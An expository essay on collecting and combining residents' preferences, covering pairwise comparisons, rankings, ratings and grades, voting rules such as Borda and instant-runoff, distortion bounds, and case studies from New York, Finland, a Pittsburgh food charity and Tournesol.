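In both neighbourhoods, the playground and the garden tie 50 to 50, and each beats the trees 70 to 30. But the playground has the most first choices and wins under instant-runoff in the first neighbourhood, while the garden does both in the second. A council that knew only the pairwise totals couldn't tell the two neighbourhoods apart.

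Asking residents to rank more options at a time doesn't solve the problem unless each question includes every option. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, proved that even if a council knew how its residents rank every set of five projects, it might not be able to tell which of the six has the most first choices. In the worst cases, no method based on such answers does better than picking a project at random, and the same is true for instant-runoff. Among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, Borda is the only one whose result can always be computed from pairwise answers. When the list is short, the council can ask each resident to name a favourite from all six.

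### What answering errors do to the result

Suppose a share p of residents prefer project A to project B. If A's supporters give the wrong answer with probability a, and B's supporters with probability b, then

observed share for A = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If 60% prefer A and everyone errs 20% of the time, A's observed share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. An error rate of q on both sides multiplies the lead by 1 − 2q, here 0.6. The number of respondents needed for the same certainty is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so the council needs about 2.8 times as many (1/0.6²) as it would if nobody erred.

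Unequal error rates can reverse the result. If 55% of residents prefer A but mistakenly choose B 30% of the time, while the 45% who prefer B mistakenly choose A only 5% of the time, A's observed share is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 41%. Asking more residents would not correct this. The reversal could happen if A appeals mainly to people who answer less consistently, as younger people often did in Clayton and colleagues' surveys.

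If people on both sides of each pair err equally often, their errors can't reverse a majority, but they can change the Borda winner when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose the garden plan in the first table is so vague that everyone errs 30% of the time on questions about it, but never on the other pairs. The garden's majorities shrink to 54% against the trees and the playground and 60% against the library. It is still the Condorcet winner, but its average win rate falls from 65% to 56%, while the trees' average rises from 58% to 60%, making them the Borda winner. Before using Borda scores, a council should therefore check that it has described all the projects equally clearly.

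When most people get a factual question wrong, researchers can sometimes recover the correct answer by also asking people to predict what others will say. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 60% of people say yes and expect 90% to say yes, while the other 40% say no and expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is then 78%. Only 60% actually say yes, which is less than predicted, so the method chooses "no". It works when the people who know the right answer also know that the mistake is common.

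Hosseini and colleagues extended the method to rankings and tested it with 720 people on 60 questions. Each question asked about four countries' populations, four films' earnings or four paintings' prices. People's own answers were on average about as accurate as random guesses. When people ranked the options and also predicted the most common ranking, the method identified both the top option and the full order better than standard rules such as plurality, Borda and Copeland, even though the standard rules used three times as many votes. A council could use it to estimate which project will cost most. It would be a poor way to find out which project residents want, because a minority preference is not a sign of expertise.

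### How many questions a rule requires

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, measured how much voters have to communicate to determine a winner under different rules. They assumed the most efficient procedure, in which each question can depend on earlier answers, and counted the bits that voters send in the worst case. Naming a favourite among 100 options takes a voter about 7 bits, while ranking all 100 takes about 525. Plurality required the least communication of the rules they studied, and finding a Condorcet winner required less than Borda. Borda and Copeland's rule were among the most demanding, and in the worst case each requires roughly as much information as every voter's full ranking.

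A council can run instant-runoff voting without asking every resident for a full ranking. Residents first name their favourite project. The council then repeatedly eliminates the least popular project and asks only its supporters for their next choice among those left. With six projects left, the least popular has at most a sixth of the votes, with five left at most a fifth, and so on. Starting from six projects, residents therefore answer at most 1 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3, or 1.95, questions each on average. Conitzer and Sandholm used this procedure to set an upper limit on the communication that instant-runoff needs. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, proved that no procedure can improve on it by more than a constant factor. However, some residents have to wait for the others and then answer again.

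Finding a Condorcet winner doesn't require a vote on every pair either. The council can hold a knockout tournament in which each match is a majority vote. A Condorcet winner can't lose a match, so if there is one, it must win the tournament. The council then puts the winner against every project that it hasn't yet faced. With m options, the tournament takes m − 1 votes, and its winner has faced at least log₂ m opponents, rounded down. The two stages together need at most

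2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2

majority votes. Procaccia (2008), in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*, is often credited with this result, but *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) traces it to earlier work by Balasubramanian and colleagues and notes that no method can guarantee fewer. Borda has no such shortcut. Halpern and colleagues proved that a method that always finds the exact Borda winner from pairs must, in the worst case, ask about all of them.

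| | 6 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes to find a Condorcet winner or show that none exists | at most 8 | at most 192 |
| Majority votes to guarantee the exact Borda winner | 15 | 4,950 |
| Average choices per resident for instant-runoff | at most 1.95 | at most 4.7 |

Each majority vote in the table involves the whole neighbourhood, or a sample large enough to reveal the majority. If the council used only a few residents per match, one unlucky result could eliminate the Condorcet winner.

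The 4,950 votes for Borda are compatible with the far smaller number of answers Lee and colleagues needed, because Halpern and colleagues based their proof on a case in which every pair except one is tied. Someone who misses that pair picks the wrong winner, but the scores are so close that the mistake matters little. Random pairs work well because an approximate Borda winner is usually good enough.

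The number of questions needed also depends on their form. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) studied questions that ask a resident for their favourite, then their second choice, and so on. (This is Nisarg Shah, not the first author of *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.) They compared the number of questions a method asks with the minimum needed to prove the same winner if one knew in advance whom to ask. For plurality, the best method asks at most twice the minimum. For Borda, they found a method whose worst-case ratio to the minimum grows no faster than the square root of the number of options. For any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of options.

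So Borda compares well when residents reveal their rankings from the top, although it takes many questions to compute from majority votes. One of Shah and Yu's methods for Borda saves questions by no longer asking residents whose remaining answers can't affect the result. If only the playground and the garden can still win, a resident who has already placed both doesn't need to be asked anything more.

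### Whether accurate pairs lead to better decisions

Even if people answer pairwise comparisons more accurately than they give scores, groups may not make better decisions by using pairs. A voting rule can turn accurate answers into a poor decision, and a good way of combining scores can remove much of their error. Researchers have tested this by asking crowds to order items whose true order is known.

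In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) gave people on Mechanical Turk two tasks. In one, people ordered four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. In the other, they ordered four pictures by the number of dots. The researchers varied the difficulty and collected about 3,200 rankings for each task, then applied five rules to random groups of ten rankings. Besides plurality and Borda, they tried the following:

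- **Maximin** ranks options by their worst result in any pairwise vote.
- **Kemeny** picks the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences.
- **Thurstone** fits latent values to the pairs.

Mao and colleagues first ran simulations in which errors followed standard statistical models. Plurality was consistently the worst at finding the best item, and Borda was among the best. With real people, Borda was among the rules that most often missed the best item, while plurality did much better than predicted and was never the worst. For the complete order, plurality and maximin made the most mistakes, and the other three rules did about equally well.

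The reversal is hard to explain. Mao and colleagues had expected the models to fit the puzzles badly because people put in very different amounts of effort. Some guessed at a glance, while a few wrote computer programs to find the answers. But the models also failed for the dots, where extra effort should have mattered less.

A rule that uses only first choices did about as well at choosing one winner as four rules that use pairwise information, and first choices can't be worked out from pairwise totals. Everyone in the experiment gave full rankings, and the researchers extracted the pairs from them, so the results don't show that pairwise questions are inaccurate. People asked about two pictures at a time might have made fewer mistakes.

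*Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs* (Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) did include direct comparisons. Three hundred people ordered sets of two, three, five and six images by the number of dots, then saw the same images one at a time and estimated each number. The sets came from a pool of 30 images with 50 to 79 dots each. The group's order of all 30 images was closer to the true order when people had ranked larger sets. It was most accurate with sets of six and least accurate with pairs.

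The larger sets had a big advantage, because the 300 people together ordered 4,500 pairs in the six-image task and only 300 in the two-image task. So people may still judge a single pair more accurately, but the result shows that a group can gain more from the extra information in a short ranking than it loses in accuracy.

Kemmer and colleagues also found that the method of combining scores mattered a great deal. Of the nine methods they used to order the images, averaging the estimates and taking their median were always among the three worst. The three best included one that used the same estimates to calculate differences between images, and two that used both estimates and rankings. Each person saw only a few of the 30 images, so some people's tendency to give higher numbers than others could distort the averages but not the differences. People ranked the images before estimating, which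 may have made their estimates more consistent, and Kemmer and colleagues caution that their results apply only to dot counting so far.

Lee and colleagues favour voting rules over ratings partly because, in a study from Finland, people's star ratings varied with the rating they had just given. After giving an idea one star, people gave the next idea one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. After giving five stars, they gave one star 22% of the time and five stars 39% of the time. Earlier answers may have influenced later ones, but the same pattern would appear if some people were more lenient than others. Adjusting each person's scores would largely correct for differences in leniency.

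A council with six projects could ask each resident to compare a few random pairs and then name their favourite of the six. If the Condorcet winner, the Borda winner and the project with the most first choices are the same, the choice of rule makes no difference. If they differ, as the garden and the playground did in the first table, the council has to decide whether it cares more about first choices or broad support. The council should decide this before it sees the answers, so that it doesn't appear to pick a rule for its result.

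## What comparisons leave out: strength of preference

Suppose three residents choose between the playground and the library repairs. Two of them value the playground at 6 and the library at 5. The third values the playground at 1 and the library at 9. The playground wins by two votes to one, although its total value is 13 and the library's is 19. Nobody made a mistake, so repeating the question wouldn't help. A majority margin shows only how many residents prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it.

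Adding up the values assumes that a 9 from one resident means as much as a 9 from another. The council can't check this assumption directly, and it is a problem for most of the remedies below.

### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of the loss. In the example, the best project is worth 19/13, or 1.46, times as much as the winner. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest this ratio can be, over all the values that people might have:

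distortion = worst case of (total value of the best option / total value of the option chosen)

If values had no limit, the third resident could value the library at a million, and the ratio of the library's total value to the playground's would be enormous. Most researchers therefore assume that each resident's values add up to 1. With two projects, anyone who votes for the playground then values it at 1/2 or more. If a share p of residents votes for the playground and it wins, the library's total value can be at most (2 − p)/p times the playground's. This maximum is 3 for a tie, 2 for a two-thirds majority and about 1.2 for a 90% majority, so a larger majority limits how much better the library could have been.

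With more projects, the same votes can be consistent with very different strengths of preference. For example, 300 residents might all rank the trees second, with 100 putting the playground first, 100 the library and 100 the garden. The trees beat every other project by 200 to 100, so they are the Condorcet winner. If residents care only about their favourites, the trees are worth nothing to anyone. If they like the trees as much as their favourites, the trees are worth 150 and each of the others 50. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner therefore has unlimited distortion, and so does Borda.

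*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) explains why plurality's distortion is at most m² for m projects, or 36 for six. With n residents, the winner has at least n/m first choices, and each of those residents values it at 1/m or more. Its total value is therefore at least n/m², while no project can be worth more than n. No rule that avoids chance can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The best rules that include a lottery have a distortion that grows only with the square root of m.

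A council can also calculate how bad each choice could be given the rankings it actually received. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast method, based on a proof that the worst case always occurs when each resident values their top few projects equally and the rest at zero. For the 100 residents who ranked four projects in the last section, the worst ratio is 5.6 for the garden, 5.8 for the playground and 8.7 for the library, with no limit for the trees. The garden does worst if its 35 supporters like all four projects equally while everyone else cares only about their own favourite. The garden wins every majority vote, but on this measure it is only slightly safer than the playground.

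These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) studies values drawn at random. If every value is equally likely to fall anywhere between two non-negative limits, even a project picked at random is worth on average at least half as much as the best one. Voting loses the most value when a few people care a great deal and the rest hardly care. The paper constructs a case in which, on average, only about one person in the whole group cares about any project at all, and no voting rule does much better than picking at random.

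### When preferences depend on distance

The limits are much lower if nobody can have an unusually large stake in the outcome. Suppose the council must choose between two sites for a playground, and everyone prefers the nearer one. Half the residents live at site B, and the other half live midway between the sites and lean very slightly towards A. The vote is a tie, so the council might pick A. If the sites are 1 km apart, the average walk to A is 0.75 km, three times the 0.25 km average for B.

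A tie can't produce a worse result. Let D be the distance between the sites, and suppose half of the n residents prefer A. Each of them lives at least D/2 from B, so the residents' total distance to B is at least nD/4. Choosing A instead adds at most D for each resident who prefers B, or nD/2 in total. That is at most twice the total distance to B, so the total distance to A is at most three times the total distance to B.

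Researchers use the same geometry for political opinions, with distance standing for disagreement. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, with any number of options, no rule that avoids chance can guarantee a ratio below 3, and that a rule discovered in 2020 guarantees a ratio of 3. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) describes a simpler one called Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has points, and the option that loses the last point wins.

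Both rules need full rankings. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that if a council knows only the share of residents who prefer each project to each other project, the best possible guarantee lies between 3.18 and 3.83. Copeland's rule guarantees 5. Pairwise totals therefore lose little compared with rankings here. However, the model suits a choice between sites better than one between a playground and a library. It assumes that no resident can gain or lose more than the distance between two options, which rules out the third resident in the opening example.

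### What a few scores add

A council can reduce distortion by asking for a ranking and then a few scores. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) analyses a method in which each person gives the value of their top k options, and the option with the highest total wins. With m options, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/k, even if the sum of values differs from person to person.

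| Options each person scores | Guarantee with 6 options | Guarantee with 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 6 | 100 |
| Top 2 | 3.5 | 50.5 |
| Top 3 | 2.7 | 34 |

The method works because a project outside a resident's top k can't be worth more to them than the average of the k projects they scored. The council can therefore use the scores to calculate an upper limit on the value of the projects a resident didn't score.

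For long lists, Amanatidis and colleagues use a binary search. Each person gives a numerical value to their favourite option, and the council then looks for the last option in their ranking that is worth, say, at least half as much. It starts in the middle and halves the remaining list with each answer, so 100 options take about seven questions. Repeating the search for other fractions keeps the distortion below a fixed limit, and the number of questions per person grows only as the square of the logarithm of m, the number of options. Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that any method that doesn't use randomness needs at least on the order of log m questions per person to keep the distortion below a fixed limit.

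The guarantees still depend on a common scale. If any answer could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the guarantee would be four times weaker, so 3.5 would become 14. With six projects, asking for all six scores is easier than making them comparable.

### The case for grades

In 2007, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a method that replaces numbers with words. Each voter gives every option a grade, such as excellent, very good, good, acceptable, poor or reject. The option with the highest median grade wins. If two options tie, the method removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians, as often as necessary.

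Balinski and Laraki argue that people grade more naturally than they rank. Teachers and wine judges grade all the time, and a voter can grade each candidate without comparing it to the others. Unlike comparisons, grades also show whether voters think any option is good enough.

The evidence on which format feels more natural is mixed. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, most people thought ranking suited attractiveness better, but fewer thought so for intelligence. The larger difficulty is that people may not mean the same thing by a grade. Balinski and Laraki think familiar words provide a common language, but the experienced judges in Carterette and colleagues' study often disagreed about which web pages were "Good". Clear descriptions of each grade should help, though residents have no training or agreed standard for judging a playground.

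People may also exaggerate their scores. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, point out that adding up scores maximises total value only if people answer honestly. In the opening example, the two playground supporters could give it 10 and the library 0. If the third resident does the opposite, the playground wins by 20 points to 10, and the scores show no more than ordinary votes would. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, found that strategic scoring can in theory make the result arbitrarily bad, but that the result stays close to the best possible if people reach their final scores by adjusting to each other in certain natural ways.

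Medians resist exaggeration because someone whose grade is already above the median can't raise the median by grading higher. They also give no extra weight to people who honestly feel strongly. In the opening example, the median value is 6 for the playground and 5 for the library, so majority judgment picks the playground, as the vote did. It can even reject a project that wins both the vote and the total. Suppose three residents value the playground at 9, 6 and 2, and the library at 10, 5 and 3. Two of the three prefer the library, which also has the higher total (18 against 17), but the playground has the higher median. Majority judgment is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether residents consider a project acceptable, but it is poorly suited to giving weight to a minority with a lot at stake.

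### Whether badly calibrated scores still help

Keeping only each person's order discards useful information from their ratings, even when everyone uses the scale differently. Wang and Shah (2019) proved this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assuming only that each person gives better items higher scores. Their result holds even when an opponent who wants the rating-based method to fail chooses how each person uses the scale.

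In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer sees both items, so their orders contain nothing and a rule based on orders can only guess. Picking the item with the higher score is no safer, because one reviewer may always score higher than the other. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores:

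P(pick the higher score) = (1 + gap/(1 + gap)) / 2

In one example, item 2 is better than item 1. The first reviewer would score item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 5, while the more generous second reviewer would score them at 6 and 8.

| Who scores what | Scores for items 1 and 2 | Gap | Chance of picking item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer scores item 1 | 1 and 8 | 7 | 94% |
| First reviewer scores item 2 | 6 and 5 | 1 | 25% |

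The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 59% of the time. It works because the gap between the scores is smaller when the worse item gets the higher score. Generosity and quality both widen the gap if the generous reviewer scores the better item, but they offset each other if that reviewer scores the worse one. The rule is right more than half the time for any two scales on which better items get higher scores. No deterministic rule can guarantee this, because for each one there are scales on which it is right no more than half the time.

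The guaranteed advantage can be negligible. If the second reviewer gave 1,006 and 1,008 instead of 6 and 8, the gaps would be 1,007 and 1,001, and the rule would be right about 50.0001% of the time. In simulations in the longer version of the paper, Wang and Shah (2018) had one reviewer add a full point to true values between 0 and 1. The rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, or roughly 45 errors in 100 decisions instead of 50. When both reviewers reported the true values, it made 25% fewer errors than guessing, although picking the higher score would have made no errors.

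Wang and Shah extended the result to larger groups and to rankings of many items, but it mainly corrects a theoretical belief. They limit it to careful evaluations such as peer review, and acknowledge that in quick online tasks people's scores may not even match how they would rank the items. A council would also struggle to defend a lottery that sometimes picks the lower-scoring project. If each resident scores all six projects, the council can compare scores given by the same person, which removes the effect of differences in leniency without a lottery.

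### Asking how much better

Another approach keeps the comparison but also asks how large the difference is. In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty proposed a scale from 1 to 9, on which 1 means that two options are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. The method treats these numbers as ratios.

Ratios provide a check on consistency. If a resident says that the playground is worth twice as much as the garden, and the garden three times as much as the trees, then the playground should be worth six times as much as the trees. Suppose the resident says four. For three options, let k be the implied ratio divided by the stated one, here 6/4 = 1.5. Saaty's index of inconsistency is then

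index = (k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3) − 2) / 2

which gives 0.009. Koczkodaj (1998), in *Testing the accuracy enhancement of pairwise comparisons by a Monte carlo experiment*, cites 0.1 as the usual limit, so this is a small slip. If the resident had said that the trees were worth twice as much as the playground, k would be 12 and the index 0.36. The scale itself can force an inconsistency too: ratios of 5 and 3 imply 15, but the highest possible answer is 9.

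To turn the answers into values, the council can multiply each project's three ratios, including a ratio of 1 for the project against itself, and take the cube root. In the first case, this gives 2 for the playground, 1.14 for the garden and 0.44 for the trees, which are 56%, 32% and 12% of the total.

Koczkodaj tested ratio questions by having students estimate the lengths of bars on a screen. They first judged each bar as a percentage of the total, then compared the bars in pairs, saying how many times longer one was than the other. With three bars, the average error was 4.2% for ratios and 11.6% for percentages. With six, the errors were 3.8% and 16.6%. The gap is large, but the ratio questions always came second, after the students had seen the bars, and six bars required 15 ratios but only six percentages. Length also has a true zero and an obvious meaning for "twice as long", and the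 worth of a playground has neither. In the image-quality experiment described earlier, asking how much better one picture was took longer than asking only which was better, and it didn't reduce the noise.

Even perfect ratios don't show how much one resident cares compared with another. Once the council converts the ratios to percentages, every resident has 100 points to share out. Most distortion research likewise assumes that everyone has the same total. In the opening example, the percentages would be enough for the library to win, with 181 points to the playground's 119. But a resident who would barely notice any of the projects would still have as much influence as one whose daily life depends on the library.

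### Matching with a slider

*Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (Xu, McRae and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking people to adjust one option until it matches another. In its example, a person sees a $2 bus ride that takes 40 minutes and a taxi ride that takes 10. They move a slider to raise the taxi fare until they like the two equally. The person only has to compare the two rides, but the answer is a number with a clear unit, in this case dollars.

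A council could ask residents how many street trees would be as good as the playground. If Anna answers 60 for the playground and 40 for the garden, and every tree is worth the same to her, then the playground is worth one and a half times as much to her as the garden. Ben may answer 90 for the playground because he cares less about trees, so the two residents' answers aren't directly comparable. Asking for sums of money has the same problem, since richer people can afford to name higher ones. People may also give extra weight to whatever feature the answer is measured in, as they did in Slovic and Lichtenstein's experiments with bets.

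Xu and colleagues' evidence comes from a simulation of a different task, learning which features make items seem similar. A computer needed about 600 slider answers, but at least 1,000 ordinary comparisons or rankings, to reach the same accuracy. If real people were equally accurate with both, sliders would save time unless each answer took more than about 1.7 times as long as a comparison. But people may well be less precise with a slider than with a simple choice, and the simulation can't show by how much because its simulated people never made mistakes.

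### Combining ratings and comparisons

Instead of choosing one format, the council could use both and fit a single set of latent values. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, do this with a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary option. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, we can write it as

P(thumbs-up for i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wᵢ − t)/σ))

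This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a threshold, t, in place of the second option. The model estimates both t and the latent values from the answers, so it also shows which projects residents actually like. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, the model still can't distinguish a lenient resident from an enthusiastic one.

The formula also shows that comparisons have the greatest advantage over ratings when both options are far from the threshold. Take the latent values from earlier (playground 8, garden 7, library 5, bicycle lane 4), with t at 5 and σ at 1. The playground gets a thumbs-up 95% of the time and the garden 88%. Such predictable answers reveal little, so one direct comparison between the two is as informative as about 12 ratings split equally between them. For the library and the bicycle lane, which are near the threshold, a comparison is only as informative as about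 four ratings. If a comparison takes as much effort as eight ratings, the council should use ratings for the middle of the list and comparisons for the top.

Fageot and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this reasoning. They gave simulated users a fixed amount of effort to use on 100 items. When ratings and comparisons took equal effort and the computer chose items at random, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mix of the two. The researchers then looked for a realistic setting in which mixing would do better. They made a comparison take three or eight times as much effort as a rating, made a few items far better than the rest, and measured accuracy mainly on the top items. The users rated items first, and the computer used those ratings to pick promising items to compare.

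In that setting, a mix of the two formats worked best. In one version, which also told the model which of five groups each item belonged to, accuracy at the largest budget rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to more than 0.9 with a mix (1 would be perfect). The proportions made little difference as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget. No real people took part, and the simulation allowed any number of independent ratings of the same item. One person couldn't provide these, but a large group could if many residents rated each item and had similar tastes.

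This approach suits long lists. If the public sent in a hundred suggestions, the council could first collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each, then ask residents to compare the dozen most popular.

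## Pairwise questions in practice: surveys, lawmaking, allocation and AI training

In 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office was updating the city's sustainability plan and had a long list of public suggestions. It wanted to hear from residents who don't usually come to public meetings, so it put a pairwise survey online that anyone could answer.

### New York's wiki survey

A wiki survey is a survey that respondents help to write. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe one in New York that ran on their free website, All Our Ideas. The Mayor's Office supplied the first 25 ideas. Visitors saw two at a time and picked the better one for "creating a greener, greater New York City", or clicked "I can't decide". They could answer as many questions as they liked and add their own ideas. The office checked new ideas for duplicates and unsuitable content before the site showed them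 to others.

In about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas. The office accepted 244 of them, which brought the list to 269. Those 269 ideas form 36,046 possible pairs, so the average pair got less than one response, but the average idea appeared about 240 times. To help ideas added later catch up, the site favoured pairs with few responses. A pair with no responses was up to five times as likely to appear as a pair with four.

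The site showed visitors a simple score for each idea:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A new idea starts at 50. After winning its first three comparisons, it scores 80, above an idea that has won 180 out of 240, which scores 75. The formula doesn't account for the strength of an idea's opponents, and it gives someone who answers 100 questions 100 times the influence of someone who answers one. For their own analysis, Salganik and Levy fitted a Thurstone model that estimates how much each respondent values each idea, using other people's answers to fill gaps. They then calculated the chance that an idea would beat a random other idea for a random respondent. This gives every respondent equal weight and ranks ideas by the average win rate that also determines the Borda score. The two methods gave similar results, with a correlation of about 0.95.

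Respondents had written eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The top one was to keep the city's drinking water clean by banning fracking in its watershed. An official said the office would have talked about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking. Another popular idea was to plug ships into the electricity grid in port, which combined energy and freight, two areas the office handled separately.

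Respondents wrote eight of the top ten ideas, but they had also written 91% of the ideas on the list. If it made no difference who wrote an idea, about nine of the top ten would have been theirs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran a similar survey about education, in which respondents wrote 81% of the ideas and seven of the top ten. Salganik and Levy report that respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' ideas in both surveys. Respondents' ideas still took most of the top ten places because there were so many of them and their scores varied more.

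Neither survey tested pairs against another format. Salganik and Levy chose pairs for practical reasons. People can answer any number of questions, and new ideas can be added at any time. Respondents can't easily promote a favourite, because the site chooses which pairs they see, and they can't say that they like everything equally. None of these advantages depends on comparisons being more accurate than ratings. Salganik and Levy left it to future research to repeat questions, look for cycles and compare the results with those of other methods. The respondents were volunteers, so the results describe only the people who took part.

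*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) raises a different objection, that comparisons may be of little use when the options don't compete. New York could both ban fracking and plug its ships into the electricity grid, so a respondent's choice between them doesn't show whether they want both. The objection is weaker when a council can afford only one project.

### The Finnish traffic law

Finland invited citizens to help reform its law on off-road traffic in three stages, first identifying problems, then proposing solutions and finally evaluating the proposals. Lee and colleagues used the third stage to study how many random comparisons a group needs to estimate Borda scores. Participants had ranked random selections of the ideas on each topic, and the researchers split these rankings into 72,003 pairs, or about 234 per person. They then simulated a pairwise survey by drawing the pairs in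 random order, repeating the process 100 times for each topic.

The number of comparisons needed rose roughly in a straight line with the number of ideas. For a 5% error, it was

comparisons = 191 × ideas − 517

With ten ideas, this comes to 1,393 comparisons, or between four and five for each of the 308 participants. With six ideas, it comes to 629, or about two each. The line is only a rough fit, since it gives a negative number of comparisons for two ideas.

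The simulation probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Lee and colleagues judged each estimate against scores from the same 72,003 pairs, so the error had to reach zero once the simulation had used them all. People might also have answered separate questions differently from how they ranked the ideas. Participants had also given some ideas star ratings, so Lee and colleagues could have compared the two formats directly. They used the ratings only to see how one influenced the next, and did not report whether ratings and rankings favoured the same ideas.

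### Sharing out donated food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with organisations that can use it. Its dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but someone first had to decide how far volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put this question to the people involved. (This is Min Kyung Lee; David Lee led the Finnish study.)

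The 23 participants were three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each question described two imaginary recipients and asked which should get a donation. The descriptions included travel time, number of clients, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions in an hour while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a Thurstone model to each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact.

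Unlike the work in New York and Finland, this project also tested an alternative to comparisons with the same people. Fifteen participants each wrote a scoring rule that set how many points a recipient should get for each fact. Most then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the model built from their earlier ones. Finally, all fifteen saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the model from their comparisons and five chose their written rule.

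The researchers also checked how well each model predicted a person's answers to 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with both results, the models built from comparisons averaged 83% and the written rules averaged 78%. This test favoured comparisons, because the new questions were in the same format and many participants had finished their comparison model last, after thinking through their rules. The 83% may also be close to the best any model could do, since people repeat their own answers to hard moral choices only about 80% of the time. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had earlier reported roughly 90% for the same charity, where many people had answered up to 100 questions.

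Participants' remarks suggest that they thought differently when comparing pairs than when writing a rule. Some felt they had been inconsistent, particularly in the first few comparisons. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. The same volunteer found writing a rule "robotic", while someone from a food pantry found it easier because it left the emotion out.

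One staff member prioritised travel time when she compared recipients, as she did in her daily work, but her written rule favoured poor areas. She chose the model from her comparisons because it matched what she thought mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the model from his comparisons predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case decisions. Predictive accuracy can't settle this disagreement, because measuring it means treating the case-by-case answers as correct.

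For each donation, every participant's chosen model ranks the available recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The participants helped to set the weights, on average giving 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were so few staff, each had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation. The dispatcher sees the top 12 recommendations and makes the final choice.

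Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers' choices | Algorithm's first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer journeys. But it used both the five written rules and the models built from comparisons, and the researchers did not test either alone. Dispatchers had often chosen whichever recipient was convenient or came to mind, so the improvement may have come from applying anyone's stated priorities consistently.

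Participants generally thought the process was fair. Several liked the Borda count because it gave every organisation a score instead of counting only first choices. One volunteer was less sure, because she had worked hard on her model and could not tell whether others had done the same.

### Recommending videos

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. An algorithm turns the answers into a score for each video, which the site uses to recommend videos.

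Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) decided against ratings in *Tournesol* because they feared that contributors would overuse the ends of the scale. They also feared that mathematics videos, for instance, would get lower ratings for reliability if their reviewers were stricter. Comparisons avoid the second problem only if enough people compare mathematics videos with other kinds. In the early data, the comparison graph had a dense centre, but many videos had only weak links to the rest.

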